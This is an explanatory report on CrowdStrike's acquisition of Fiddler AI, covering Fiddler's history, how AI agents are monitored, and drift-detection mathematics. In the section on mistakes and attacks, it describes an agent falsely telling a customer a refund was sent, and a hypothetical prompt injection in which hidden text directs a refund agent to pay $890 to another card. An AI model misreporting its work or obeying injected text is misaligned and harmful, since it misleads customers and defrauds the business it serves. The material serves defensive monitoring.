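# CrowdStrike's November 2026 agreement to acquire Fiddler AI

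## What was agreed, and the ideas needed to follow it

CrowdStrike is an American cybersecurity company whose main product, the Falcon platform, protects businesses' laptops, servers and cloud systems against intruders. On 3 November 2026, at its Fal.Con Europe conference in Barcelona, CrowdStrike announced a definitive agreement to buy Fiddler AI, a startup in Palo Alto, California, whose software monitors machine-learning models and AI agents. An AI agent is a language model (a program that generates text) that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as databases, browsers or code. CrowdStrike intends to build a new Falcon product, Falcon Observe, on Fiddler's software. It announced the purchase of a second startup, Dreadnode, on the same day.

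The deal combines two kinds of product that developed separately. Security companies look for attackers and try to stop them. Fiddler sells to engineers who want to know why their own software gave a wrong answer, often when no attacker was involved. CrowdStrike is betting that businesses running AI agents will want both from one supplier.

Krishna Gade, a co-founder, runs Fiddler. According to Deutscher (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, developers use the company's platform to test agents before launching them. They can try different models and settings to find the least risky combination, and when an agent still produces something it shouldn't, they can trace its steps to find the one that went wrong. Once the agent is in use, Fiddler's own models filter its inputs and outputs.

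Dreadnode's software attacks AI systems so that their owners can find weaknesses before attackers do. It runs more than 100 known attack methods, according to Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*. One is prompt injection, which hides text in what a model reads to try to make it follow an attacker's instructions. The software then ranks the problems it finds by severity. Otto places Dreadnode before an agent's launch and Fiddler after it, but this division is only approximate, since he also says Fiddler evaluates agents before they go into use.

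### Price, payment and closing

CrowdStrike gave no price for either company. The reported prices, about $400 million for Fiddler and $95 million for Dreadnode, come from the *Wall Street Journal*. Otto, Deutscher and Alspach (2026, *CrowdStrike’s 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe*) all took their figures from the *Journal*, so their articles don't independently confirm them. The *Journal* is a serious outlet, and the figures are probably about right.

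Otto reports that CrowdStrike expects to pay mostly in cash and the rest in its own shares, which it will hand over gradually as the recipients meet certain conditions. Buyers of startups commonly use such shares to keep founders and engineers from leaving. The arrangement doesn't seem special to Fiddler, since CrowdStrike also expected to pay "predominantly in cash" when it agreed to buy Seraphic, a browser-security company, earlier in 2026. None of the three journalists says whether the $400 million includes the shares. That matters somewhat for judging the price, because shares that an engineer earns by staying for several years are closer to wages than to payment for a company.

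CrowdStrike expects to complete the purchase in the fourth quarter of its fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 November 2026, two days before the announcement, and ends on 31 January 2027. (Otto dates the announcement to a Monday, but 3 November was a Tuesday, the day given by Alspach and by dpa-AFX's *CrowdStrike To Buy Dreadnode, Fiddler AI To Boost AI Trust* (2026).) A definitive agreement is a signed contract that binds both sides, but the purchase closes only once they have met its conditions. The conditions here are the customary ones, which for an American purchase of this size usually include clearance by the antitrust authorities. Until the closing, Fiddler remains a separate company, and anything CrowdStrike announces about the combined product is a plan.

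As of early December 2026, there was no report that the deal had closed and no confirmed price. CrowdStrike filed its quarterly results with the US securities regulator on 23 November. secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026), an automated summary of that filing, contains nothing on Fiddler. The accounts end on 31 October, three days before the announcement, so they would not show a payment. A confirmed price may not appear until the annual report for the year ending in January, because companies often itemise acquisitions in the notes to their accounts.

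According to the filing, CrowdStrike held $5.37 billion in cash at the end of October, and Fiddler's reported price is roughly 7% of that. CrowdStrike also generated $474.4 million in free cash flow (the cash left over after running costs and investment) in the quarter ending that month, which is more than Fiddler's reported price and slightly less than the price of the two startups together. This may be why CrowdStrike published no terms. A listed American company has to disclose the terms of an acquisition only when the deal is material to its investors, and a deal that one quarter's free cash flow would cover is arguably not.

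On the day it filed those results, CrowdStrike also announced an agreement to buy the network-security company Zscaler for about $43.9 billion, some 110 times the reported price of Fiddler. CrowdStrike counts about 8,000 Zscaler customers to whom it could sell Falcon. It will pay for Zscaler entirely in shares, so the purchase won't use the cash needed for Fiddler, though it may well require the same managers and engineers.

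### One refund, recorded twice

Four terms recur in everything that follows: agent, endpoint, telemetry and observability. A single example covers them all.

A furniture shop might use an AI agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that she wants to return an $89 lamp. The shop's refund program sends her message to a language model, along with instructions and a list of tools. The model produces text. If that text is a request in a set format to use one of the tools, such as one that looks up an order, the program carries out the request and adds the result to what the model reads next. This repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of a request.

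The program around the model, not the model itself, accesses the database and the payment service, using the shop's passwords and permissions. Apart from what it learned in training, the model can use only the text the loop has gathered so far, so an error in that text at one step can spoil every later step.

The refund program runs on a server. Servers and laptops are both endpoints, meaning devices that run software. CrowdStrike built its business on the sensor, a small program that its customers install on their endpoints. People in security have long called such programs "agents" as well, and CrowdStrike still advertises a "single lightweight-agent architecture", in which the agent is the sensor. The sensor is unrelated to AI agents, though both may run on the same machine.

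Telemetry is the stream of records that a running system sends to a monitoring tool. The sensor's telemetry shows which programs started on the server, which files they opened, and which other machines they connected to. The refund program can send telemetry too, but only if the shop's developers have added code to report its steps. If they have, the lamp refund leaves two sets of records, one from the sensor and one from the refund program.

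| Step | Telemetry from the sensor on the server | Telemetry from the refund program |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's message arrives | An incoming connection | The full text of the message |
| The agent looks up the order | A connection to the orders database | The order, with a delivery date 45 days ago |
| The agent searches for the returns policy | A connection to the document store | Last year's policy page, which allows returns for 60 days |
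| The agent requests the refund | A connection to the payment service, with valid credentials | The amount, $89, and the reply "accepted" |
| The agent answers the customer | A connection to the mail server | The text of the email |

The shop's current policy allows 30 days. The agent paid out $89 that the shop did not owe because somebody had left last year's page in the document store, as the third row on the right shows. Nothing in the middle column looks unusual. An engineer with only the records in that column could confirm that the refund program had contacted the payment service, but could not trace the error any further.

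Observability means recording enough of a system's activity to work out afterwards what it did and where it went wrong. In the example, those records are in the right-hand column. Observability goes further than ordinary monitoring, in which someone chooses a measurement in advance and sets an alarm on it. An alarm on total refunds per hour would not go off for one lamp refund. With the full records, the engineer can ask questions nobody planned for, such as which other refunds relied on the old page.

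The word comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, where Rudolf Kálmán gave it an exact meaning around 1960. In his sense, a system is observable if one can calculate its complete internal state from its inputs and outputs over a finite stretch of time. Software engineers use the term more loosely, and considerably so for language models, because a model's internal state is an enormous collection of numbers that nobody can recover from a log of messages and tool calls. The records in the table show that the agent received the wrong page and then issued the refund, but one can only infer that the page caused the refund. The inference is a very good one here, though other cases are harder, and the engineer could test it by running the same request again with the right page in place.

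### Mistakes and attacks

A security team checking the lamp refund would find no attack, because the right program used valid credentials to contact an approved service. Otto makes a similar point about the gap CrowdStrike wants to fill, saying that an agent can have all the proper permissions and still make a bad decision, ignore its instructions or report work that it never finished. At the furniture shop, for example, the payment service might reject the refund and the agent might still email the customer that her money is on its way. The customer would then have received a false statement from the shop, even though no intruder was involved.

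If the customer's message also contained a line of white text on a white background telling the agent to refund $890 to a different card, that would be prompt injection, which is a security matter. The middle column of the table would look the same, because the agent would still contact the same services in the same order with the same credentials. Only the right-hand column contains the text that shows the attack, so the security team needs the engineers' records.

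In a statement that Deutscher quotes, Gade made the broader claim that AI security and observability are converging. His case is strong when the problem is prompt injection, but weaker when it is the outdated policy page. The page is an ordinary fault for someone in customer service or software to fix, and it is not obvious why the shop would want to hear about it from its security supplier.

Some cases lie in between. Alspach reports that AJ Shipley, CrowdStrike's chief product officer, told journalists the hardest agent to catch is one that behaves abnormally without breaking any rule. CrowdStrike's answer is to learn how each agent normally behaves and flag departures. This could catch a refund agent that suddenly starts sending money to unfamiliar cards. It would probably miss the lamp case, because an agent that has read the same outdated page every day for a year is behaving normally,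 and a baseline learned during that year includes the mistake.

The two jobs also have different deadlines. To prevent the $890 payment, a check has to finish before the request reaches the payment service, so it has a fraction of a second, and each false alarm delays an honest customer's refund. Working out what happened to the lamp can wait until Thursday, but it requires the shop to have kept complete records, perhaps for months, including everything its customers wrote. Those records take up storage and are a new collection of private data that somebody could steal.

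George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, called Fiddler "the flight recorder for every agent". The comparison is accurate, but it may claim less than he intended. A flight recorder stores instrument readings, control movements and cockpit voices. Investigators use these to work out why an aircraft crashed, sometimes after years of argument, but the recorder can't prevent the crash. Other products are designed to stop agents, including the AI Kill Switch that CrowdStrike (2026) introduced on the same day.

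In announcing the Fiddler deal, CrowdStrike (2026) promised more than recording. It said Fiddler's software would let businesses see what every agent did, understand why, and prove that it "stayed within its task". Seeing what an agent did requires complete records. Understanding why requires an inference from those records, which may be wrong. Proving that the agent stayed within its task requires both, plus a description of what the task allowed, written beforehand and precise enough to compare with the records. Even in the simple case of the furniture shop, whether the agent stayed within its task is open to dispute, because it broke the 30-day rule by following a policy page from the shop's own document store.

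## How Fiddler developed from explaining models to monitoring agents

Krishna Gade and Amit Paka founded Fiddler in October 2018, when no language model could have processed a refund. Most models that businesses used then predicted a single thing in one step from a row of inputs. For example, a model might use income and age to predict whether a borrower would repay a loan. Fiddler built its first product to show why a model had made a particular prediction. It has added products as customers adopted new kinds of AI, and it still sells its earlier ones.

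### The News Feed debugger

Before joining Facebook, Gade worked on search at Microsoft and Twitter and on data systems at Pinterest. He started on Facebook's News Feed in 2016, when the company was being criticized over propaganda and fake news before the US election, according to *Why investors are backing this former Facebook manager’s ‘explainable A.I.’ startup* (Vanian, 2021). His team built tools for the engineers whose models determined which posts each user saw.

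In 2012 the feed had relied on logistic regression, a simple formula that weights each input and turns the total into a probability. Four years later it combined several large models, including neural networks, Gade told the podcast Datacast. When a colleague complained about a strange post, engineers could spend hours working out whether the data, the model or one of its inputs was at fault. An intern on Gade's team started building a debugger, which showed whether an outdated model was running, whether someone had set up an experiment wrongly, and which inputs had raised or lowered a post's score.

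The team also built "Why am I seeing this?", which gave Facebook's employees a plain-language reason for each post in their feeds. Employees who disagreed with the reason could file a complaint. Gade calls it the industry's first large-scale explainability tool, but outsiders can hardly check this because the tool was internal at first. Facebook released a public version in March 2019, when Fiddler was five months old. Facebook said in *More Clarity, More Control* (2019) that it had never before put information about ranking directly into the app.

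Gade thought there was a business in such tools because most companies, unlike Facebook and Google, could not afford to build them. He had known Paka for nearly 20 years, first as a classmate in graduate school and then as a colleague at Microsoft. Paka had already founded two startups and worked on product recommendations in Samsung's shopping apps. Insight Partners' *Fiddler Raises $32 Million in Series B Funding* (2021) lists a third founder, the chief architect Manoj Cheenath, though Fiddler's earlier investors mentioned only Gade and Paka.

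### Explaining a refused loan

Gade's first public description of the company, in Fiddler AI's *Introducing Fiddler Labs!* (January 2019), was broader than the product that followed. He complained that AI was both too expensive to put into use and too hard to trust, and pointed to the platforms that Facebook, Google and Uber had built to run their models from start to finish. By September he was offering an "Explainable AI Engine" that connected to models a customer had already built with other companies' tools. This was probably easier to sell to a bank, because the bank would not have to replace anything.

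Banks also had legal reasons to want it. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that turns down an applicant to give specific reasons, and the Federal Reserve told banks in its SR 11-7 guidance to test and document their models. A bank that uses a simple formula can find those reasons in the formula's weights, but it can't do this with a complex model.

In Fiddler AI's *Series A* (September 2019), Gade described a customer over 65 who asks for a larger credit line. The bank's model gives her a low score, and nobody at the bank can tell her why. Fiddler's software then reveals that the model was trained only on data from customers aged 20 to 60. Gade admitted that the case was hypothetical, since banks vet their models before using them. An attribution, a number for how much each input contributed to a prediction, could show that her age lowered the score, but someone would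 have to examine the training data to discover that it stopped at 60.

He also said the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, gives customers a "right to explanations for any automated decision". This overstates the law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", mainly for significant decisions made without human involvement.

Investors worried about discrimination too. Lightspeed's *Fiddler Labs and the Future of AI* (2019) explained the venture-capital firm's early investment partly by the risk that models would discriminate by race, religion or sex. Insight Partners later cited the Apple Card, whose customers had complained in 2019 that women got lower credit limits than men. New York's financial regulator had reported finding no unlawful discrimination three months before Insight's announcement, but it did criticise the card's transparency, which is closer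 to the problem Fiddler set out to solve.

Vanian describes how the software tested a loan model by changing one input, such as the applicant's salary, recording the new prediction, and building a log of how each input affected the result. Gade conceded to Vanian that explaining models was often still hard. If a company has stripped race from its data to protect privacy, for example, it can't easily test whether the model works worse for people of colour. IBM, Microsoft and Google were selling similar tools and had many more customers.

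### Monitoring models in use

A bank can't tell from an explanation of one refused loan whether its model has become worse since last year. The Covid pandemic made that question urgent. Gade told Datacast that lenders had left some risk models untouched for more than a year, and then unemployment and interest rates changed within weeks. He recalled that the accuracy of inventory predictions at one company, he thought Instacart, had fallen from 90% to 60%.

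Fiddler AI's *Explainable Monitoring*, published early in the pandemic, argued that many businesses noticed such failures only when sales or losses moved. Lenders had particular difficulty because a borrower may take months to default, and the bank can't measure a model's accuracy until then. Fiddler responded with monitoring tools, launched at the VentureBeat Transform conference, that raised an alert when a model's inputs or predictions drifted from those in its training data. Engineers could then use the older explanation software to find which input was responsible, according to Fiddler AI's *Announcing Fiddler’s Latest Suite of ML Monitoring Capabilities Powered by AI Explainability*.

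The founders later presented this as a lesson learned from customers. Fiddler AI's *Fiddler Series C* (January 2026) says they started with explanations and moved to monitoring because models change once they are in use. The products did appear in that order. But Gade had already promised continuous monitoring in September 2019, months before the pandemic, so Covid was probably more important in selling the idea than in prompting it.

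Fiddler made the combined product generally available in June 2021 under the name Model Performance Management. Customers could run it in their own data centres or in the cloud, and it could process tens of thousands of predictions a second, according to Fiddler AI's *Announcing Series B and General Availability of Enterprise-Ready Fiddler*. By April 2023 the company had renamed the product AI Observability.

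### Language models and guardrails

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and businesses began to build products on language models. The output of these models is harder to check than a loan model's score, which the bank can eventually compare with whether the borrower repaid. A language model returns paragraphs that may contain an invented fact or somebody's home address, and often no later event shows whether an answer was good.

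Fiddler responded in May 2023 with Auditor, a free, open-source tool that rewords a prompt and checks whether the model's answer changes. Fiddler demonstrated the tool in *Fiddler Introduces End-to-End Workflow for Robust Generative AI*, where an OpenAI model gave the desired answer to only one of five rewordings. Fiddler chose the prompt, so the result shows that the problem existed but not how common it was.

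Auditor tested models before launch. In November 2023 Fiddler extended its monitoring of models in use to cover invented statements, toxic language and personal data. It tied the release to President Biden's week-old executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. Customers could also define their own measures. Fiddler AI's *Monitor and Analyze LLM Hallucinations, Safety, and PII with Fiddler LLM Observability* describes one that combined the price of each call to OpenAI with the number of replies users rejected, to find out what its chatbot really cost.

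These earlier tools told customers about a bad answer only after the model had given it. On 22 January 2025 Fiddler AI introduced Guardrails, which scores prompts and responses while an application runs and can block them, so Fiddler could now stop some attacks as well as record them. The scores come from Fiddler's own small models, now called Centor models. Two months later the company made Guardrails work inside NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's toolkit for the same job.

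### Agents and the control plane

In July 2025 Fiddler began promoting its tracing of agents' steps. On 27 January 2026 it announced a more ambitious plan to build a "control plane" for AI. Network engineers use the term for the part of a network that decides where traffic may go, as distinct from the equipment that carries it.

Gade and Paka compared an agent to a distributed system, in which many separate programs cooperate and any of them can fail. One request may set off searches, tool calls and calls to several models, any of which may return a plausible but wrong answer. They wrote that a record of the steps "only tells you what happened". A control plane should also enforce rules while the agent runs, score its work consistently and limit its spending. At the furniture shop, the control plane would have to block the fraudulent $890 refund and stop an agent that kept calling the model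 all night after each failed attempt.

In January the control plane was still partly a plan, and the press release, reproduced in Benhamou Global Ventures' *Fiddler Raises $30M Series C* (2026), described it in the future tense. By July, Fiddler was selling it as a product made up of monitoring, evaluation, guardrails and reports for auditors (Fiddler AI, *The AI Control Plane for Enterprise Agents*). Fiddler had sold most of those before, so the name covers a good deal of older software. The company also called its control plane "neutral", a description that customers may question once CrowdStrike owns it.

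Coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's behalf, were a gap in the plan. A business knows about the refund agent it has built, but may not know how many of its developers are running coding agents, or with what permissions. On 10 April 2026 Fiddler confirmed that it had bought Lumeus, a company that enforced security rules on coding agents, but did not publish the price. Lumeus's software worked in developers' editors and command lines, and at the connections between agents and outside tools, while Fiddler's covered agents already serving customers. According to Fiddler AI's *Fiddler Acquires Lumeus to Extend the AI Control Plane to Coding Agents*, the two companies had shared observations for two years and kept hearing security chiefs ask how many coding agents they had and where these ran.

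To show the need for monitoring, Fiddler cited a finding that 80% of developers admit to bypassing security policies when they use AI coding tools. The figure comes from Snyk, which sells security software for developers and so has an interest in the result. Fiddler also claimed that no other company could cover coding agents from writing code to running it, but gave no comparison with rival products.

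In April Fiddler offered the combined product only to "design partners", customers who test unfinished software and help shape it. The version it described in July removes personal data and passwords from the text going to and from the model, and reports what each developer's agents cost. According to Fiddler AI's *AI Control Plane*, the product checks text in both directions because an agent can pull in private records through a tool and then copy them into an answer or code.

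The July version connects to a gateway, a server through which a business already sends its calls to language models. It is easy to install because nobody has to change the agents. But a gateway handles only the traffic with the model. If a coding agent deletes a folder, the gateway can record the model's instruction and whatever the agent reports afterwards, but not the deletion itself. An agent that connects to a model by another route leaves no record there. Fiddler's July description does not mention Lumeus or controls inside the developer's editor, so it is unclear how much of the purchased software was in use by then.

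Fiddler's latest announcement, on 16 November 2026, was a collaboration with the chipmaker AMD. It came 13 days after CrowdStrike announced the acquisition. AMD said it would combine its processors, and the software for running AI on them, with Fiddler's monitoring and guardrails. Customers could run both on their own machines. EconoTimes' *AMD Announces Fiddler AI Collaboration to Monitor Agent Activity* (2026) points out that AMD named no customer deployment and gave no launch date, performance results or costs. Fiddler had announced similar arrangements with Nvidia in May and October 2025, so the AMD collaboration probably adds little beyond a choice of hardware for now.

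### Investors and customers

Fiddler says it has raised $100 million in total.

| Date announced | Round | Amount | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Seed | Not published separately | None named separately |
| 30 September 2019 | Series A | $10.2 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners and Lux Capital |
| 17 June 2021 | Series B | $32 million | Insight Partners |
| April to July 2023 | Separate investments by Alteryx, Mozilla and Dentsu | Not published | None |
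| 12 December 2024 | Series B extension | $18.6 million | None named |
| 27 January 2026 | Series C | $30 million | RPS Ventures |

Insight Partners put the combined seed round and Series A at $14.2 million, which brings the published amounts to $94.8 million. The remaining $5.2 million may be due to rounding or may include the 2023 investments. Mozilla (2023) said it was not publicising the amount it invested, and neither Fiddler AI's *Alteryx Ventures Announces Strategic Investment in Fiddler* nor its *Dentsu Ventures Invests in Fiddler, Enabling Responsible AI* gives a figure.

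Some investors had their own business reasons to back Fiddler AI. The company raised the 2024 extension mainly to improve its monitoring of language models. When Fiddler announced the round, Capgemini, a consulting firm that invested in it, said it would build Fiddler into the service it uses for clients' AI projects. Cisco and Samsung also invested.

Gade looked for his first customers in finance and often flew to New York to meet them. By 2021 Fiddler's customers included the payments company Brex, the games publisher 2K and the advertising company Bigabid. In July 2026 Fiddler listed Mastercard, Ally, AIG, the health insurer Elevance and the audience-measurement company Nielsen among its customers. It also said then that its revenue had more than quadrupled in 18 months, but gave no starting figure.

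Brex's head of data science, Hoda Eydgahi, said in 2021 that Fiddler's monitoring suited the company's scale. Nielsen's chief executive, Karthik Rao, called Fiddler "fundamental to our AI strategy" in a statement that ITDigest quotes. Both statements come from announcements of Fiddler's funding, so they are weak evidence of how well the software worked, though good evidence that Brex and Nielsen used it.

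Fiddler's best-documented government customer is the US Navy. Fiddler reports that a Navy programme office cut the time needed to update its target-recognition models by 97%. Fiddler also says that in June 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit, which tries out commercial technology for the American military, gave it a "success memo", which records that a trial project met its goals and can let the military buy the product without a new competition. In May 2025 the Defense Department chose Fiddler for an award from a programme that pays to bring new technology into service faster. The memo and the award suggest that the military found the software useful. The 97% cut is harder to credit to Fiddler alone, because updating such a model also means collecting and labelling new images and retraining the model, and monitoring software does only part of that work.

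## Monitoring predictive models: detecting drift and explaining predictions

A loan model estimates an applicant's risk of default even when its inputs are wrong. If a database fault replaces every applicant's income with zero, the model still scores all of them and the bank's software stores the scores. No error message appears, because every program has run as written.

The bank could catch the fault by comparing the scores with whether borrowers repaid, but it would have to wait for the defaults. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a payments company may likewise confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a customer's complaint, and a subscription service knows that someone has left only after a period of inactivity. A bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

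The inputs, however, are available the same day, so monitoring software looks for drift, a change in a model's inputs or outputs compared with a reference period, as an early sign of trouble. Fiddler AI calls drift "a great proxy metric for performance decline", while Leest and colleagues describe its correlation with actual performance losses as weak. Both can be right about particular models, and the disagreement stems from how the software measures drift.

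### From a baseline to an alert

An engineer first picks a baseline, the data against which the software will compare new records. This is usually the model's training data, but Fiddler AI also accepts a fixed set of past predictions or a rolling window. Fiddler AI's *Creating a Baseline Dataset* explains that with a one-month rolling baseline, the software compares today's data with data from a month ago, and tomorrow it moves both dates forward by a day. Rolling baselines suit businesses with regular cycles, but they can miss slow changes. If applicants' incomes fall by 1% a month, they are 11% lower after a year, though no single month looks unusual. A comparison with the training data would reveal the fall, but it would also keep setting off alarms about changes that the engineers had investigated and accepted long ago.

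Next, Fiddler sorts the values into bins. By default, it divides a numerical column into ten bins of equal width between the lowest and highest values. This can hide large changes in columns such as income. If one applicant earns $10 million, each bin is about $1 million wide and nearly everyone else falls into the lowest, so ordinary incomes could halve without moving anyone to another bin. In May 2026, Fiddler addressed this problem by letting customers set their own boundaries for up to 15 bins (Fiddler AI, *Release 26.9 Notes*, 2026).

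Then the software compares the shares in each bin. Fiddler offers two measures. The population stability index, or PSI, comes from credit scoring:

PSI = sum over all bins of (current share − baseline share) × ln(current share ÷ baseline share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a lender sorts its applicants into three income bands, and their shares change from 50%, 30% and 20% to 30%, 30% and 40%.

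| Income band | Baseline share | Current share | Difference | ln of the ratio | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $40,000 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| $40,000 to $80,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Over $80,000 | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.20 | +0.693 | 0.139 |

The products add up to about 0.24. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a fall in one band can't cancel a rise in another. The index is zero when the shares match and has no upper limit. An empty bin would make it infinite, so Fiddler adds one to the count in every bin. With 100 applicants in each period, this lowers the index in the example from 0.24 to 0.23, and with 10,000 it makes no visible difference.

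Fiddler AI's *Measuring Data Drift with the Population Stability Index (PSI)* shows that the index is a form of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. For a current distribution A and a baseline E, the divergence is the sum of A × ln(A ÷ E). Swapping A and E gives a different value, and the PSI is the sum of both values.

Fiddler's other measure, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, never becomes infinite. The software averages the two distributions, computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each from that average, and takes the mean of the results. In the example, the average is 40%, 30% and 30%. The baseline diverges from it by 0.0305 and the current distribution by 0.0288, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.030.

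Fiddler's product reports the Jensen–Shannon *distance*, which is the square root of the divergence and is about 0.17 in the example. The product abbreviates the distance as JSD, which Fiddler's researchers used for the divergence in 2023. Engineers need to know which measure they are using, because an alarm set at 0.1 would go off for the distance but not for the divergence on the same data. The range also depends on the base of the logarithm. Fiddler AI gives the distance a range of 0 to 1, which is exact for base 2, but natural logarithms give a maximum of about 0.83.

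There is nothing proprietary in this arithmetic. DataRobot, a competitor, shows the PSI in its interface and offers the Jensen–Shannon divergence to programmers.

### When to sound the alarm

The last choice is the threshold. Fiddler repeats the credit industry's rules of thumb that a PSI below 0.1 means two populations are similar and a PSI above 0.2 means the lender should build a new model on more recent data. By these rules, the lender in the example should start rebuilding, because its PSI is 0.24.

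These rules do not account for how many records the software has compared. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested the 0.2 threshold on a public dataset about people's incomes with 14 inputs. He simulated 30 days of monitoring, drawing each day's records from the same data as the baseline, so any alarm was false. With 50 records a day, the index set off an alarm on all 30 days. It did so on 29 days with 100 records, about 12 days with 150 and fewer than two with 200. With 300 records, there were almost no false alarms.

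Small samples explain most of this. Even when nothing has changed, chance alone gives a PSI of roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of new records. For ten bins and 50 records that is 9 ÷ 50, or 0.18, so with 14 inputs, at least one will pass 0.2 almost every day. A lender with 50 applications a day would do better to compare whole months. Singh used bins that each held an equal share of the baseline, but the equal-width bins Fiddler uses by default are just as noisy.

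Singh also tried the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It averaged at most 0.4 days of false alarms and, when he gradually shifted people's ages, detected the change on up to 90% of days. He recommends it as a default, but his figures for it need some caution. He reports that a stricter threshold, meant to account for testing many inputs at once, cut false alarms substantially, yet his tables show the same counts with and without it. The PSI result is more reliable because it matches the result expected from the arithmetic.

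Monitoring also depends on alerts reaching someone. From Release 26.17 until a repair described in Fiddler AI's *Release 26.30*, a form in Fiddler's new interface saved the wrong identifier for PagerDuty, a service that pages engineers when something breaks. Alerts on predictive models that customers had set up through the form never paged anyone, although the form still showed PagerDuty as selected.

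### Harmless drift and invisible failure

Suppose the lender's model correctly forecasts that 10% of the lowest income band will default, 5% of the middle band and 2% of the highest. When richer people start applying, the average forecast falls from 6.9% to 5.3%, and actual defaults fall with it. The PSI of 0.24 reflects a real change in the applicants, but the model works as well as before, so a lender that followed the rule of thumb would pay for a new model it did not need.

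Now suppose the mix of applicants stays at 50%, 30% and 20%, but a recession doubles the default rate in the lowest band to 20%. Both drift measures are zero. The model's scores haven't drifted either, because they depend only on the inputs. The lender expects 6.9% of its borrowers to default, but 11.9% do.

Feature drift is a change in a model's inputs, and concept drift is a change in how those inputs relate to the outcome. Comparing inputs alone can't reliably detect concept drift, so the lender also needs outcomes, which arrive only after a delay. It might learn something sooner from early signs such as missed first payments, or from economic news.

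A third possibility is that the records have changed but the world has not. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which customers will cancel. Customers may start listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. Or a join, which matches records across tables, may fail and fill in zeros for customers who listen as much as before. The activity column can look the same either way, but the service may need to retrain its model if listening has fallen and needs to repair the table if the join has failed. Retraining on the faulty table would produce a model that treats inactive customers as loyal.

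They then compared two existing methods of estimating a model's accuracy without waiting for outcomes. Importance weighting gives more weight to old customers who resemble the new ones, which assumes that the population has changed. Optimal transport pairs new records with old ones and keeps the old outcomes, which assumes that only how the data is recorded has changed. The researchers measured each method's error in estimating the F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1.

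| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well when its assumption holds, but otherwise its estimate is worse than if the service had assumed that nothing had happened. Leest and colleagues propose recording which joins and tables have failed, reproducing those faults on old data with known outcomes, and measuring how much accuracy the model loses. This generally improved the estimates in their experiments, which used real datasets but simulated faults. A business can use the method only for parts of its data pipeline that it already monitors.

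Fiddler recognises the same two causes in its documentation, and its interface has a tab for data errors beside the one for drift. The data-error tab helps an engineer find a broken column but doesn't show how much that column matters. Leest and colleagues point out that losing a whole group of columns may do little harm, while a short delay in updating one important column may do a lot.

Some researchers try to predict a model's loss of accuracy directly instead of detecting drift. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) tracks disagreement among predictive models. Roughly, if several models that fit the old data equally well start to differ on the new data, the old data are no longer enough to determine the right prediction. The paper reports few false alarms from harmless shifts, including on a large set of hospital records.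 However, models trained on the same past data can agree and all be wrong, as they would be in the recession example.

### Drift in text

Bins are harder to define for text because a customer's message has no lowest or highest value. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) describes Fiddler's solution. Four of its five authors worked at Fiddler, which had by then used the method in its product for 18 months.

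The software first turns each text into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then groups the baseline texts with k-means, an algorithm that places a chosen number of centres among the texts, assigns each text to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. Each group serves as a bin, because splitting each of 300 numbers into just two bins would produce more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. The software assigns each new text to the nearest baseline centre and computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of baseline and new texts across the bins.

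If a furniture shop's messages shift from 50% about deliveries, 30% about products and 20% about returns to 30% about deliveries, 30% about products and 40% about returns, the divergence is 0.030, the same as for the income bands.

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on newsgroup posts, online comments and Amazon food reviews. In the first two collections they created drift by drawing more or fewer texts from chosen categories, and for the reviews they compared 2006 and 2007 with later years. They used six kinds of embedding. Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, responded poorly to drift. TF-IDF, which counts words and gives rare ones more weight, was inconsistent, as was BERT, an early language model from Google. Google's Universal Sentence Encoder and two OpenAI models all did well, though none was always best. Using more groups made the measure more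 sensitive, but going beyond six to ten added little. Longer embeddings also helped, up to about 256 numbers.

This was useful engineering in 2023, but the experiments measured only how strongly the drift score responded to changes in the mix of topics, not whether a model reading the texts made more mistakes when the score was higher. The method also ignores how far a new text lies from its nearest centre. If customers start writing about something entirely new, the software assigns their messages to old topics and detects drift only if those topics' shares change. A single prompt injection among thousands of messages will not register.

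There is also no agreed threshold for text like the credit industry's 0.2. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) notes that distances between embeddings are hard to interpret in absolute terms, so it compares them with familiar differences. Over the years, the average embedding within one large collection of web text moved about as far as the distance between two separate collections in 2013. A business could, for example, compare drift in its messages with the difference between an ordinary week and the week before Christmas.

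More recent work connects text drift to performance. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used real prompts sent to OpenAI's models. On a scale where values nearer 0 mean a bigger difference, prompts from different periods averaged 0.54 and prompts from different places averaged 0.05. They then trained small language models on one set of prompts and compared each with one trained on prompts from the group or period being tested. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the models with mismatched training lost 73% of the comparisons.

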